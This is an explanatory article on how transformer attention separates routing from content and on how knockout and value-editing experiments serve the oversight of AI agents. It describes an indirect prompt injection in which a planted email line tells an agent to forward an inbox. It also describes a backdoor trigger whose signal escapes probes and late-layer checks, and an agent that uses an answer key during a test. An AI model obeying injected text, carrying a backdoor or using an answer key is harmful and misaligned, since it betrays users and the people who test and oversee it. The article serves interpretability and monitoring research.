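# Where a Model Reads and What It Reads: Routing and Content in the Oversight of AI Systems

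## What does it mean to separate where a model reads from what it reads?

Almost every AI system that writes text today is a transformer, a type of neural network that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues introduced in *Attention Is All You Need* (2017). A transformer produces text one piece at a time, and for each new piece it draws on the text that came before. We can describe this process in two parts. *Routing* is which sources the model reads from and how much weight it gives each one. *Content* is what those sources contribute. A source can be as small as a fragment of a word or as large as a document. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025), in *Gradient Dynamics of Attention*, use the same two words for the two halves of the transformer's reading mechanism, and they carry over fairly naturally to AI agents, which read files, web pages and messages before they act.

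People who oversee AI systems care about both routing and content. Suppose a bank's system turns down a loan application. A reviewer may want to know whether the applicant's postcode affected the refusal at all, which is a question about routing. If the system relied on the credit file, as it should have, the reviewer may still want to know what it took from the file, which is a question about content. Evidence that answers one of these questions often doesn't answer the other.

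### Tokens and the residual stream

Text enters a transformer as *tokens*, which can be whole words, pieces of words, or punctuation marks. The model looks up each token in a table and replaces it with an embedding, which is a list of numbers (512 in the original transformer, thousands in large models). Each token position then has its own vector, which starts as the embedding. Layers read from these vectors, compute, and add their results back, so at any depth a vector is the original embedding plus everything that earlier layers have added. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this vector the *residual stream* and describes it as a communication channel, because it does no processing of its own.

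After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a score for every token in its vocabulary, converts the scores into probabilities, and samples the next token (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). It then adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

Two kinds of component write to the residual stream. Feed-forward layers work on each position separately, while *attention heads* move information between positions. In a standard transformer, only attention heads can do this, so they do the routing inside the model. If a name on page one affects a word on page three, an attention head, or more likely a chain of them, carried that information there.

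### Inside an attention head

A head works with three vectors, which it computes from the residual stream by multiplying with learned matrices. The position that is doing the reading supplies a *query*. Every position available for reading supplies a *key* and a *value*. Tarasov, Ahmadi-Asl and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Methods for Language Models*, compare keys to labels or identifiers, while the values hold the information that the head will actually pass on. Vaswani and colleagues wrote the whole operation in one line:

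Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Here Q, K and V stack up the queries, keys and values of all positions, and d is the length of a key. The equation is easier to follow for a single reading position. The head takes the dot product of that position's query with each key, which gives a high number where the two match, and divides by √d so that the scores do not grow with the length of the vectors. The softmax function then raises *e* to the power of each score and divides by the total. This yields the *attention weights*, a set of positive shares that sum to one. Finally the head multiplies each value by its share and adds up the results:

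output = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

In a language model, the sum includes only the reading position and the positions before it, because a mask sets the weight of every later position to zero.

The queries and keys fix the weights a₁ to aₙ and then drop out of the calculation. The values play no part until the last step. Elhage and colleagues made this explicit by writing the head directly in terms of the residual stream. Call the residual stream vector at the reading position xᵢ and the vector at a source xⱼ. Leaving out the √d, the score and the contribution of that source are

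score = xᵢᵀ (W_Qᵀ W_K) xⱼ

contribution = aᵢⱼ (W_O W_V) xⱼ

where W_Q, W_K and W_V are the matrices that make queries, keys and values, and W_O is the matrix that writes the head's result back into the stream. The query and key matrices only ever appear multiplied together, and so do the value and output matrices. Elhage and colleagues call the query-key product the *QK circuit*, which determines where the head reads, and the output-value product the *OV circuit*, which determines what the head writes from there. No matrix belongs to both. They conclude that the choice of tokens to move information from is "completely separable" from what the head reads there and how it writes it. Once the attention weight on a source is fixed, the effect of that source depends on the source alone.

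This separation holds within the algebra of one head, but both circuits receive the same residual stream as input, so content written by earlier layers helps set the routing in later ones. *Progress on Attention*, by Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues, describes the two halves with the questions "where is information moving to/from?" and "what information is being moved?" It reports preliminary evidence that trained models tie the two together, so researchers should study them jointly.

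A model can also read from different places through different attention heads. The original transformer ran eight heads in parallel in every layer, each with its own matrices, so a token could read mostly from a name through one head and mostly from a comma through another. Anyone who wants one number for how much the model relied on a source has to choose how to combine many attention maps.

### The KV cache

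A model generates one token at a time, and the keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows. The software stores them in the *KV cache* and reuses them, which avoids a great deal of recomputation at each step. Tarasov and colleagues point out that each step needs only the newest token's query. According to *From Tensor Buffer to Distributed Memory Hierarchy* (2026), the model compares this query with all the stored keys, uses the resulting weights to mix the stored values, and then adds one new key-value entry at each layer.

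The cache is convenient for an overseer because everything that earlier text contributes to the next step passes through it, apart from the identity of the token just generated. In the ordinary design, the cache also separates routing from content. It stores a key for each earlier token, which affects how much later tokens read from it, and a value, which is what they read.

Some memory-saving designs make routing and content harder to separate. In grouped-query attention, several heads share one set of keys and values but keep their own queries, so they can spread their attention differently over the same stored values. Multi-head latent attention caches one compressed vector per token, from which the model reconstructs the keys and values of all heads. Editing that vector can change both routing and content.

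### An example with three sources

Suppose a head reads from three sources, A, B and C, with scores of about 1.95, 0.69 and 0. Raising *e* to these powers gives roughly 7, 2 and 1, and dividing by their sum, 10, gives attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the values are 10 at A, −5 at B and 0 at C, the output is 0.7 × 10 + 0.2 × (−5) + 0.1 × 0 = 6. In a real head the values are vectors, and the same sum is computed for each coordinate.

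| | Weights on A, B, C | Values at A, B, C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 10, −5, 0 | 6 |
| Routing changed: A and B swap weights | 0.2, 0.7, 0.1 | 10, −5, 0 | −1.5 |
| Content changed: A's value becomes 4 | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 4, −5, 0 | 1.8 |

The swap moves half of the head's attention from a value of 10 to a value of −5. These values differ by 15, so the output falls by 7.5. A swap between two sources with equal values would not have changed the output, however much attention moved. The edit to A's value lowers that value by 6, and since A has a weight of 0.7, the output falls by 4.2. The same edit at C would have lowered the output by only 0.6.

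Source C receives a tenth of the attention but adds nothing to the sum, so a reader who looked only at the weights would overestimate its contribution. The output alone is also ambiguous, because a result of −1.5 could come from the swapped weights or from the original weights with a value of about −0.7 for A. Telling these cases apart requires looking inside the head or intervening on it. Researchers can intervene on the weights with *attention knockout*, which blocks a position from attending to a source, or on the values with *value zeroing*, which keeps the attention weights and sets the source's value to zero.

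Routing is much easier to inspect than content. As Oskin (2026) points out in *Legible-by-Construction*, an attention pattern is a set of shares over positions, which anyone can plot, whereas a value is a dense vector, and there is no reason to expect its individual coordinates to match anything a person could name. Routing is attractive for oversight mainly because one can see that a head reads heavily from a certain paragraph without a theory of how the model encodes that paragraph's meaning.

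However, Sawant and Krejčí (2026), in their review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, caution that attention indicates where information may flow, but not what the information is or whether the prediction needed it. The position a head reads from can also be misleading. Elhage and colleagues believe that the residual stream at a position often carries information about other tokens, which earlier heads have put there. So a late-layer head that reads from the position of the word "refund" may be collecting information from three sentences earlier.

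### From a head to an agent

An *agent* here is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools. It searches, opens files, runs code or sends messages, and chooses each next step based on the results so far. A typical log lists these events in order. The recorded items include instructions, retrieved documents, tool calls and their outputs, memory operations and messages between agents (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *From Agent Traces to Trust*).

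Such a log is weaker than a record of routing. It shows which files an agent opened, and so what text was available for the model to read, but not how much that text weighed in any particular action. In terms of the example above, the log lists A, B and C but omits the 0.7, the 0.2 and the 0.1. Similarly, Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026) argue in *AgentTrails* that chronological logs obscure the dependencies between an agent's actions and the material it uses and creates.

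*Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (Liu, Venkateswaran and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from airline customer service that shows why even a good list of influences may not be enough. An agent cancels a reservation. The basis for calling the cancellation tool is the airline's policy and the user's confirmation, but the reservation number comes from the user's original request, so the action has no single source. An auditor checking compliance needs to see the policy, while one who suspects that the agent cancelled the wrong booking needs to see the request. Liu and colleagues therefore make the auditor's question part of the input to their method. The method recovers a basis for the action in the visible history, which they distinguish from what caused the action inside the model.

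Wang and colleagues distinguish two relations that people easily confuse when they ask what an action was "based on". A source *influences* an action if it helped cause it, and *supports* the action if it gives a good reason for it. A false entry in an agent's memory can cause an action without supporting it. An overseer who finds a good justification for an action in the log has found support for it, but the agent may have acted on something else.

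Whether a question is about routing or content also depends on the size of the sources. Which sentence of an email the agent used is a question about content if each source is a whole document, but about routing if each source is a single sentence. An overseer who finds content hard to decode can therefore sometimes divide the sources into smaller pieces and ask about routing again. This doesn't help when the question is how the model understood a sentence that it certainly read.

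### What an overseer wants from each view

Routing is most useful when a source is off limits. If a lender is forbidden to use postcodes, or an agent taking a test has found the answer key in a neighbouring folder, relying on that source is itself the violation. The overseer does not need to know how the model represented the postcode or what it concluded from it. Finding no reliance on the source is less conclusive than finding some, because the agent may have copied the answer into its own notes earlier, and routing would then show it reading the notes instead of the answer key.

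An overseer learns very little from knowing that an agent used a permitted source. An agent that pays invoices, for example, has to read them. The overseer needs to know whether the agent took only the amount due from an invoice or also the new bank details that a fraudster added at the bottom.

Analysing *prompt injection* requires both the routing view and the content view. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists it in its *Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) among the ways an agent can end up taking consequential actions outside its intended scope. According to the Forum, the attack arises when a system doesn't clearly separate trusted instructions from untrusted outside data. In the direct form, the user types the malicious text. In an *indirect prompt injection*, someone plants an instruction in outside material that the agent reads while doing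 its user's task. Say a user asks for a summary of the day's email, and one message contains a line telling the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The agent has to read that message to do its job, so knowing that it did is no use. A sharper routing question is whether the model drew on the user's request or the planted line when it wrote the command to forward the mail. The content question is whether the model took the line as something to summarise or as an order.

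Researchers often answer content questions with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property from a model's internal states. They run the model on many texts with known labels (say, with and without a planted instruction), save the residual stream vector at some layer, and fit a simple rule that predicts the label from the vector. Then they test the rule on texts that weren't used to fit it. Probing doesn't change the model, and Sawant and Krejčí liken linear probes to thermometers inserted into the hidden layers. They also say the main limitation is that a probe can detect information in a state without showing how, or whether, the model uses it.

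Researchers commonly score probes and other detectors by *AUROC*, the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen positive case a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A value of 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Suppose a detector scores two attacked runs of an agent at 0.9 and 0.4, and two clean runs at 0.6 and 0.1. The attacked run scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of an attacked run and a clean one, so the AUROC is 0.75.

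AUROC measures how well a detector ranks cases. It does not determine where to set the alarm threshold or reflect how rare positives are, and that rarity can matter a lot for a monitor in daily use. A detector with an AUROC of 0.98 might, at one threshold, catch 90% of attacked runs and wrongly flag 5% of clean ones. If attackers reach one run in a thousand, then among 100,000 runs it catches 90 of the 100 attacks and raises 4,995 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in fifty points to a real attack.

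## How do experiments block a route, and how do they change what it carries?

To test whether a model's answer depended on a source, researchers run the model normally, run it again with one part of the computation edited, and compare the two answers. Attention plots and probes do not establish this dependence. Editing the attention weights tests routing, and editing the values tests content. The two edits are easy to confuse because either can stop a head from using a source, but they give different results even in the example with three sources.

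### Attention knockout

In an attention knockout, the experimenter sets the reading position's score for a source to minus infinity just before the softmax. Since *e* to the power of minus infinity is zero, the source gets no weight, and the softmax scales up the remaining weights so that they sum to one. The source keeps its key and value, so other positions can still read it. The experiment therefore tests only whether this position needed to read that source directly at the layers where the knockout was applied.

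In the example, the head gave A, B and C weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, their values were 10, −5 and 0, and the output was 6. Knocking out A divides all the attention between B and C in their old ratio of two to one, so the output becomes ⅔ × (−5) + ⅓ × 0, or about −3.33. Subtracting A's contribution of 7 would have given −1. The rest of the drop comes from the rise in B's weight from 0.2 to 0.67.

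For a source with weight a and value v, in a head with output o, the general rule is

output after knockout = (o − av) / (1 − a)

change in output = (o − v) × a / (1 − a)

So the size of a knockout effect depends on how far the source's value lies from the head's output. Knocking out C, which contributes nothing, moves the output from 6 to 6.67. If A, B and C all had the value 10, knocking out A would change nothing, even though A supplied 70% of the output.

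### How a fact reaches the last token

In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) proposed attention knockout to follow a fact through a model. They tested GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 prompts each, keeping only prompts that the model completed correctly. A typical prompt is "Beats Music is owned by", which the model should complete with "Apple". "Beats Music" is the subject, and the other words express the relation.

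The model predicts the next word from the last position, so Geva and colleagues blocked that position from reading the subject tokens and, in separate runs, the relation tokens. They blocked each route in one window of neighbouring layers at a time (9 of the 48 in GPT-2, 5 of the 28 in GPT-J), moved the window through the network, and recorded how far the probability of the correct word fell.

Blocking the subject had the largest effect in the middle and upper layers, where the probability fell by up to 60%. Blocking the relation lowered the probability by 35% to 45%, and this drop came in earlier layers. So the last position takes in the relation first and the subject afterwards. Word order alone does not explain this, because the pattern also held when the relation came first in the sentence.

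A finer version of the experiment left only one subject token open at a time. The prediction usually survived if that was the last token of the subject, but its probability typically fell by 50% to 100% if it was any other. We would expect this in a model where each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, because only the last token of a name can attend to the whole name.

Knockout shows which route information takes but not what the information is, so Geva and colleagues also translated internal vectors into the vocabulary words they most resembled. By the upper layers, the vector at the last subject token resembled many words associated with the subject. Cancelling the early feed-forward layers reduced the share of such words by about 88%, while cancelling attention layers reduced it by less than 30%. They concluded that the early feed-forward layers gather facts about the subject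 at its last token, and that the last position, once it has the relation, retrieves the fact that fits. Their conclusion about content is less certain than their conclusion about routing, because translating vectors into words is only an approximation, especially in early layers.

### Value zeroing and value replacement

Value zeroing leaves the attention weights unchanged, so applying it to A in the example gives −1, exactly what remains after subtracting A's contribution. It measures how much the source's content added, given where the model read.

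*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues, 2023) introduces a method for scoring how much one token draws on another. The method zeroes the second token's value vector in every head of a layer, recomputes the first token's vector at the end of the layer, and measures how far that vector has moved. It keeps the second token in place because deleting it would change queries and keys, and so shift attention among all the other tokens.

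One test of value zeroing used BERT, an older transformer that predicts missing words from the text on both sides. In each test sentence, a single cue word determines which word form is correct. In "The pictures of Martha ___ not disgust Anne", the blank has to be "do" because "pictures" is plural. Value zeroing rated the cue words as more important than the other methods did, while raw attention weights were worse than random scores at identifying them.

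Mohebbi and colleagues also compared the scores with the effect of blanking out each word in the input. The rank correlation was 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 for a version trained further on the task, while raw attention had correlations of −0.10 and −0.07. That was the best result of any method they tried, but a correlation of 0.3 still leaves most of the effect unpredicted.

Value zeroing and knockout both keep the source's value from reaching the reader, and in that sense they have effectively the same blocking effect, as Geva and colleagues say. However, only knockout shifts the source's weight to other sources, which accounts for the gap between −3.33 and −1.

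Value replacement also keeps the weights but swaps in a value from another run, which tests whether the answer would change if the source held something else. *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, a study of models that take both images and text, uses pairs of prompts that line up token by token, so each value has an obvious counterpart. Replacement can reveal a route that zeroing misses, because zeroing a value does little if it was already small. In *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026), zeroing the value of a heavily attended token barely affected a small model, but replacing it with an ordinary value caused large errors.

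### Cached states and transplants

KV-cache knockout edits the stored keys and values of chosen tokens, at one layer or several, to test whether later tokens need to read them there. Deleting an entry has the same effect as attention knockout for every later token. Overwriting the key and value with zeros does not, because a key of zeros produces a score of zero, and the softmax still gives that score some weight. In the example, A's score would fall from 1.95 to 0, and the weights would become 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. A would still receive a quarter of the attention but add nothing to the output, which would be −2.5.

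Experimenters can also replace the cached entries with those from a different prompt, as *Represented Is Not Computed* (2026) does to test what a route carries without deleting the route. This changes the key as well as the value, so it can make later tokens read more or less from the source.

A transplant copies part of one run, the donor, into another, the recipient. An attention-pattern transplant copies the donor's attention weights but keeps the recipient's values, so it tests whether changing where the head reads is enough to change the answer. A head-output transplant copies the sum that the head computes from both weights and values. It tests whether the head carries the relevant difference, but does not distinguish routing from content.

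Wu, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Shared Weights, Selected Computations*, used both interventions on a small model that follows arrows in a graph. Suppose the donor is at node 3, where an arrow leads to node 8. The recipient is at node 1, where an arrow leads to node 5, and its graph also has an arrow from node 3 to node 9. If the donor's attention weights make the recipient's head look up node 3, the recipient should answer 9, which neither originally answered. If the experimenter copies the head's output instead, the recipient should answer 8. The model gave the predicted answer in 78% of cases with copied attention weights and 81% with copied output.

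The table below shows each edit applied to the example. The donor has weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, values of 2, 4 and 6, and an output of 4.

| Edit | Weights on A, B, C | Values at A, B, C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 10, −5, 0 | 6 |
| Attention knockout of A | 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 10, −5, 0 | −3.33 |
| Value zeroing at A | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 0, −5, 0 | −1 |
| Value replacement at A | 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 | 2, −5, 0 | 0.4 |
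| Cached key and value of A set to zero | 0.25, 0.5, 0.25 | 0, −5, 0 | −2.5 |
| Attention-pattern transplant | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 10, −5, 0 | −3 |
| Head-output transplant | 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 2, 4, 6 | 4 |

Later layers may amplify or absorb these effects on one head. *Beyond the Sink Interpretation* (2026) reports that in a robot-control model, blocking the first token disturbed the attention layer more than zeroing its value did, but changed the robot's final action less.

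### When an edit misleads

Blocking a route can leave the answer unchanged because the information has already moved. In *What Keeps Vision-Language Models Looking at the Image?*, Osaka, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) had a model answer questions about pictures. When it answered immediately, blocking the answer tokens from reading the image caused no observed loss of accuracy, but blocking the question tokens did. The question tokens had probably already collected the information needed for the answer. Osaka and colleagues caution that zero loss does not mean the image was unused, because other pathways may compensate.

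An indirect route can also stay open when the experimenter blocks the direct one. If C cannot read A but can read B, and B has read A, then A still affects C. *Back to the Question* (2026), which studies how irrelevant images distract a model, therefore stops every text position after the final image from reading the distracting images, but a large effect then doesn't show which of those positions mattered.

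The number of blocked layers also matters. When Geva and colleagues blocked the relation tokens in one layer of GPT-2 at a time, they saw no significant change, but blocking wider windows of layers had a large effect. If a model can read the same thing at several layers, blocking one of them proves little. Researchers therefore also run cumulative sweeps, as *Progressive Cramming* (2026) does on a 32-layer Llama model. A forward sweep starts by blocking the first layer and adds later ones. A reverse sweep starts with the last layer and adds earlier ones, which helps find the depth after which the model no longer needs the source.

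An edit may put the model in a state that never occurs in normal use, so a bad answer may result only from that disruption. Geva and colleagues found that blocking the first position of the prompt hurt the prediction regardless of which word was there. When they repeated their main experiment with the first position left open, the largest loss from blocking the subject fell from 60% to 40%, so some of the original effect had little to do with the subject. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) avoids this problem by leaving the first token and the current token readable when it disables attention, which keeps the model working fairly normally.

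### Finding where a model reads a backdoor trigger

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone plants during training and that a particular phrase sets off. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) studied a harmless backdoor in Gaperon-8B, a 32-layer model. A three-word Latin phrase (nine tokens) makes the model switch from English to French. They measured the switch as the average score of a set of French tokens minus that of a set of English tokens.

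Kulumba and colleagues zeroed the cached keys and values of the trigger tokens to find where the model reads the phrase. In the forward sweep, blocking from layer 0 (the first) kept the output in English, however many further layers they blocked. In the reverse sweep, blocking only the late layers had no effect, and the switch away from English weakened gradually as the blocked range reached back to layer 17. They conclude that layers 0 and 17 are the two critical layers.

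The evidence for layer 17 is weaker. Copying that layer's attention output into a run with a corrupted trigger restored 22% of the effect on average, but the amount varied widely between prompts. Turning off the layer's attention did not reliably stop the switch.

Further transplants showed that, after the model first reads the phrase, the signal builds up at the last position mainly in layers 3 to 7, through many heads that each contribute at most about 3%. From layer 28 onwards, corrupting any of the first eight trigger tokens had little effect, while corrupting the ninth, which is also the last position, removed the switch. An overseer who checked only whether late layers were reading the phrase could therefore miss the trigger, because its signal had already moved to the last position.

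A check on content could also miss the signal that switches the model to French. Kulumba and colleagues trained probes to tell French from English in the model's internal states. The probes recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but classified the triggered text as English through much of the middle and late network. Yet corrupting the last position at any of those layers stopped the switch to French, so the signal was there in a form the probes did not detect.

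The study also shows how much the choice of corrupted baseline can affect the results. Kulumba and colleagues first disabled the trigger by replacing its embeddings with random noise, and in six of the ten cases they inspected, the model wrote nonsense such as repeated characters or fragments of code. They then repeated the main tests with common English words instead of noise. At layer 7 and above, the two baselines gave recovery figures within about three percentage points of each other. At layer 3, however, transplanting the clean state restored 1% of the effect with the noise baseline and 47% with the common-word baseline. The noise had probably corrupted the trigger positions so badly that later heads could not use them, even with the clean state in place.

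### Blocking edges and removing heads

Experimenters can also remove the heads that seem to use a route instead of closing the route itself. Khan, P and Shaik (2026) compared the two approaches in *Deneb-Vritra*, using Laya, a 421-million-parameter model that answers multiple-choice questions about a text. Each option has a name and a description, such as a department and the kinds of complaint it handles. A marker token precedes each option, and the model computes the option's score from the marker's position.

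The description is supposed to define the option, but Laya often chooses by the name instead. To measure this, Khan and colleagues moved every name onto another option's description and counted how often the model chose the option that now had the right name and the wrong description. Their fine-tuned version did this on 66.9% of 320 questions. When they stopped each marker from reading its own option's name in layers 14 to 17 (counting from zero), the rate fell to 16.2%. Accuracy on the original questions fell only from 90.3% to 90.0%.

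Removing heads did much less. Khan and colleagues ranked all 448 heads by how strongly each one favoured the name, and replaced the output of the top ones with its average. They tested both methods on two sets of options that they had not used to choose layers or heads:

| Edit | Follows the name | Accuracy with original names |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.0% | 90.3% |
| Marker-to-name edges blocked, layers 14 to 17 | 19.4% | 90.0% |
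| Top 10 heads removed | 66.9% | 87.5% |
| Top 80 heads removed | 29.4% | 41.9% |

The accuracy figures in the table cover all four sets of options. Many heads read the name, and they have other functions too. Blocking the edges removes one kind of reading from every head in those layers and leaves their other functions intact, whereas removing a head removes everything it does. Attention weights were also a poor guide to which heads mattered, since the share of attention a head gave to the name had essentially no correlation (0.01) with the effect of removing that head.

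The control experiments make the result more convincing. Blocking the markers' access to the question, the text or the other options, in the same kind of window, changed the rate by at most about six points. Blocking their access to their own descriptions raised it from 75.0% to 90.6% on the same two sets of options. Evidently the name and the description compete, and the stronger signal determines the outcome.

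In one control, blocking the markers' access to the text in all 28 layers left accuracy at 90.3%. The model could hardly answer questions about the text that accurately without using it, so the text must reach the markers indirectly through other tokens, or in the two small layers after the main network, which the block did not cover.

Khan and colleagues also examined a version that they had trained with scrambled names, so that only the descriptions were reliable. It followed the name on just 11.2% of the questions, but the rate rose to 55.9% when they blocked the descriptions in layers 14 to 17. The model still read the names, but the descriptions had been outweighing them. A test of behaviour alone would have missed this, because the low rate makes it look as if the model had stopped reading names.

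Nine of the twelve predictions written down beforehand were wrong. One was that the model would read names in its first third, but blocking there did almost nothing. All the questions were synthetic and all the checkpoints came from one family of models, so the layers involved may well differ in other systems.

### Mamba, which has no standard attention

Mamba is a family of language models that replace attention with a running state. At each step, the model scales down the old state, adds information from the new token, and computes an output from the result. Mamba has no attention weights to set to zero, so it is not obvious how to apply knockout.

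Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025), in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, get around this by writing out what each earlier token contributes to the current output. In simplified notation, the share that position i takes from an earlier position j is

Mᵢⱼ = Cᵢ × (fading between j and i) × Bⱼ

where Bⱼ governs what token j writes into the state and Cᵢ governs what position i reads out. Setting Mᵢⱼ to zero removes the contribution of j to i and leaves the other contributions to i in place. There is no softmax here, so nothing hands the missing weight to the remaining tokens. In the three-source example, this sort of knockout would give −1 rather than −3.33.

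Endy and colleagues repeated the factual recall experiment with 672 facts that all their models recalled correctly, blocking a route in nine layers at a time. In both GPT-2 and the Mamba models, the probability of the right word dropped when they blocked the route from the subject to the last token in the later middle layers. They found the same in versions of Llama 3 and Mistral, so this part of the earlier result extends beyond GPT-2 and GPT-J.

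GPT-2, however, depended on the relation words in its earliest layers, while the Mamba models depended on them in their later layers. The Mamba models also lacked GPT-2's strong dependence on the first position, which fits earlier research linking that dependence to attention weights that have to sum to one. The nine-layer window was imprecise for the smallest models, where it covered 37.5% of the network, and Endy and colleagues recommend narrower windows for them.

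Some components of Mamba's state fade slowly and others quickly, so experiments could also block them separately. On the route from the subject to the last token, blocking only the slowest third had nearly the same effect as blocking everything, while blocking the fastest third had little or none. This narrows down which parts of the state carry the fact, but it does not decode what they hold.

When Endy and colleagues stopped the last token in a Mamba-1 model from contributing to itself in the final nine layers, the probability of the correct word rose to almost 1, however low it had been before. This result remains unexplained, though they note that knockout puts a model in an unnatural condition, so some of the changes it produces may be artifacts of the edit.

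## Do changes to routing and changes to content have different effects?

Researchers have long disagreed about whether attention weights explain a model's output. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, argued that if they do, the weights should agree with other measures of which words matter, and changing the weights should change the prediction. Neither held consistently in their tests, which mainly used BiLSTMs, older networks that read a text in both directions and then apply a single attention step. One model put much of its attention on "waste" in a negative film review, yet made the same prediction when Jain and Wallace moved the attention to words such as "was". Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a model learns its weights together with its other parts, so weights made up separately for each review are not a real alternative.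 When they trained whole models to make similar predictions with different weights, the new weights differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's had, and were usually less useful than the originals for guiding a simpler model. In their view, attention can offer one explanation of a prediction without being the only one.

The example with three sources helps to explain the dispute, since moving attention between two sources with equal values changes nothing. In *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020) brought values into the analysis of transformers by multiplying each attention weight by the length of the vector that the head would write from that source. In BERT, the separator token that marks the end of a passage receives very large weights, but its vectors tend to be shortest where its weights are largest (a rank correlation of −0.69).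 The large weights and short vectors nearly cancel, so the heads collect little from the token.

### Attention sinks

The separator is an early example of an *attention sink*, a token that receives much attention but has a small value and little effect on the output. In more recent language models, the sink is usually the first token, whatever it is. Gu, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models*, counted the heads that gave the first token more than 30% of their attention on average. In Llama 3 8B, 99% of heads did so on ordinary text and 91% on random tokens. The first token's key is short but points in nearly the same direction as the queries, so the token gets a high score.

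Sinks arise at least partly because softmax weights have to sum to one. When no token is useful to a head, its attention must still go somewhere, and a token with a tiny value is a fairly harmless place for it. Gu and colleagues trained models of up to a billion parameters with a form of attention whose weights need not sum to one, and no sinks appeared. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) proves that any softmax attention model must form a sink to solve a task in which it summarises the context at a trigger token and outputs zero everywhere else. A model without the sum-to-one rule can solve the same task without a sink. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) argues that sinks are also useful because they keep the vectors of different tokens from blending too much.

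Removing a sink from the cache can do damage even if the sink holds no information about the text, because its large share of attention then goes to tokens that do have content. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023), which introduced the term "attention sink", reports that keeping the first four tokens is enough to restore a model's performance on long streams of text, but keeping only one or two is not.

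The first token's small value may matter too. In *Contribution Weights*, Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) shrank this value towards zero in Llama 3.1 8B without changing the attention weights, and the model's predictions of ordinary text got steadily worse. They found that the first token's value points slightly against the values of the other tokens, so it may cancel some of the noise that builds up from many small weights. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) adds that some heavily attended tokens have large values and can dominate a head's output. A token that looks meaningless but receives a high weight may therefore still affect what the model does.

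### Editing the action tokens of a robot

π0.5 is a robot policy, which means a model that chooses a robot's actions. It takes camera images and a written instruction, and plans 50 actions at once. The plan starts as random noise, and the model refines it in ten steps, during which each action token can read the images, the instruction and all the other actions. In the experiments below, the robot carries out the first five actions and then plans again.

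Earlier work had noticed that the first and last action tokens attract extra attention, called them sinks, and used them to decide how many actions the robot should carry out before replanning. In *Beyond the Sink Interpretation*, researchers at Duke University tested whether these end tokens behave like sinks. Together they received 5.4% of the attention among action tokens, whereas equal shares would have given them 4%. In the first layer, this excess depended on position alone. When the researchers assigned the first and last positions to two tokens from the middle of the plan, the extra attention moved to those tokens.

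The end tokens' values did not look like those of a sink. They were about as long as the average action token's value, and after weighting, each end token contributed about 1.5 times as much to the attention output as the average action token.

The researchers then edited both end tokens (0 and 49, counting from zero) in every layer while the robot attempted five simulated kitchen tasks, 50 times each. For value replacement, they substituted values from another starting scene of the same task (the donor), rescaled to the original length so that only the direction changed. They made the same replacement at pairs of interior tokens.

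| Edit | Successes out of 250 | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 113 | |
| End tokens masked | 121 | +3.2 |
| End tokens' values set to zero | 120 | +2.8 |
| End tokens' values replaced (three donors) | 104, 95, 105 | −3.6, −7.2, −3.2 |
| Values of tokens 2 and 3 replaced | 42 | −28.4 |
| Values of tokens 2 and 4 replaced | 50 | −25.2 |

The robot succeeded about as often without reading the end tokens, even though they added more than average to the attention output, so a large contribution to one layer can evidently make little difference to the final result. Giving the end tokens the wrong values was slightly worse than giving them none, and giving the interior tokens the wrong values was far worse. The size of the disturbance does not explain this gap, because with two of the three donors, replacing the end values changed the robot's actions more than replacing the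 interior values but caused fewer failures.

The researchers point out a weakness in the comparison between end and interior tokens. The robot carries out only actions 0 to 4, so it executes all the edited interior tokens but only one of the two end tokens, which may explain some of the gap. Editing token 0 alone and comparing it with one interior token would help show how much. The interior tokens were also only replaced, so we know that wrong content there does harm, but not whether the robot could manage without any.

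The effects also varied between tasks. Replacing the values of tokens 2 and 3 cut successes from 34 out of 50 to 1 when the robot had to move an object from the counter to a cabinet, but only from 30 to 28 when it had to open a drawer. Small differences in the totals mean little, because two runs of the same policy disagreed on 7% to 11% of the episodes. The random seed did not fix the order in which the graphics processor added numbers, and the resulting tiny differences can change how the robot touches an object.

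### A sink whose value made the robot worse

The token in π0.5 that does look like a sink is the start token. In the second layer, it receives 78% of the attention, and its value vector has a length of 0.73, compared with medians of 12.5 for image tokens and 6.2 for words. Its value hardly depends on the scene. When the researchers replaced it with the value from another scene, the planned actions barely changed, but setting it to zero changed them substantially. This fits the survey *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), which describes sinks as a fixed bias that adds nearly the same thing to every token's output, whatever the input.

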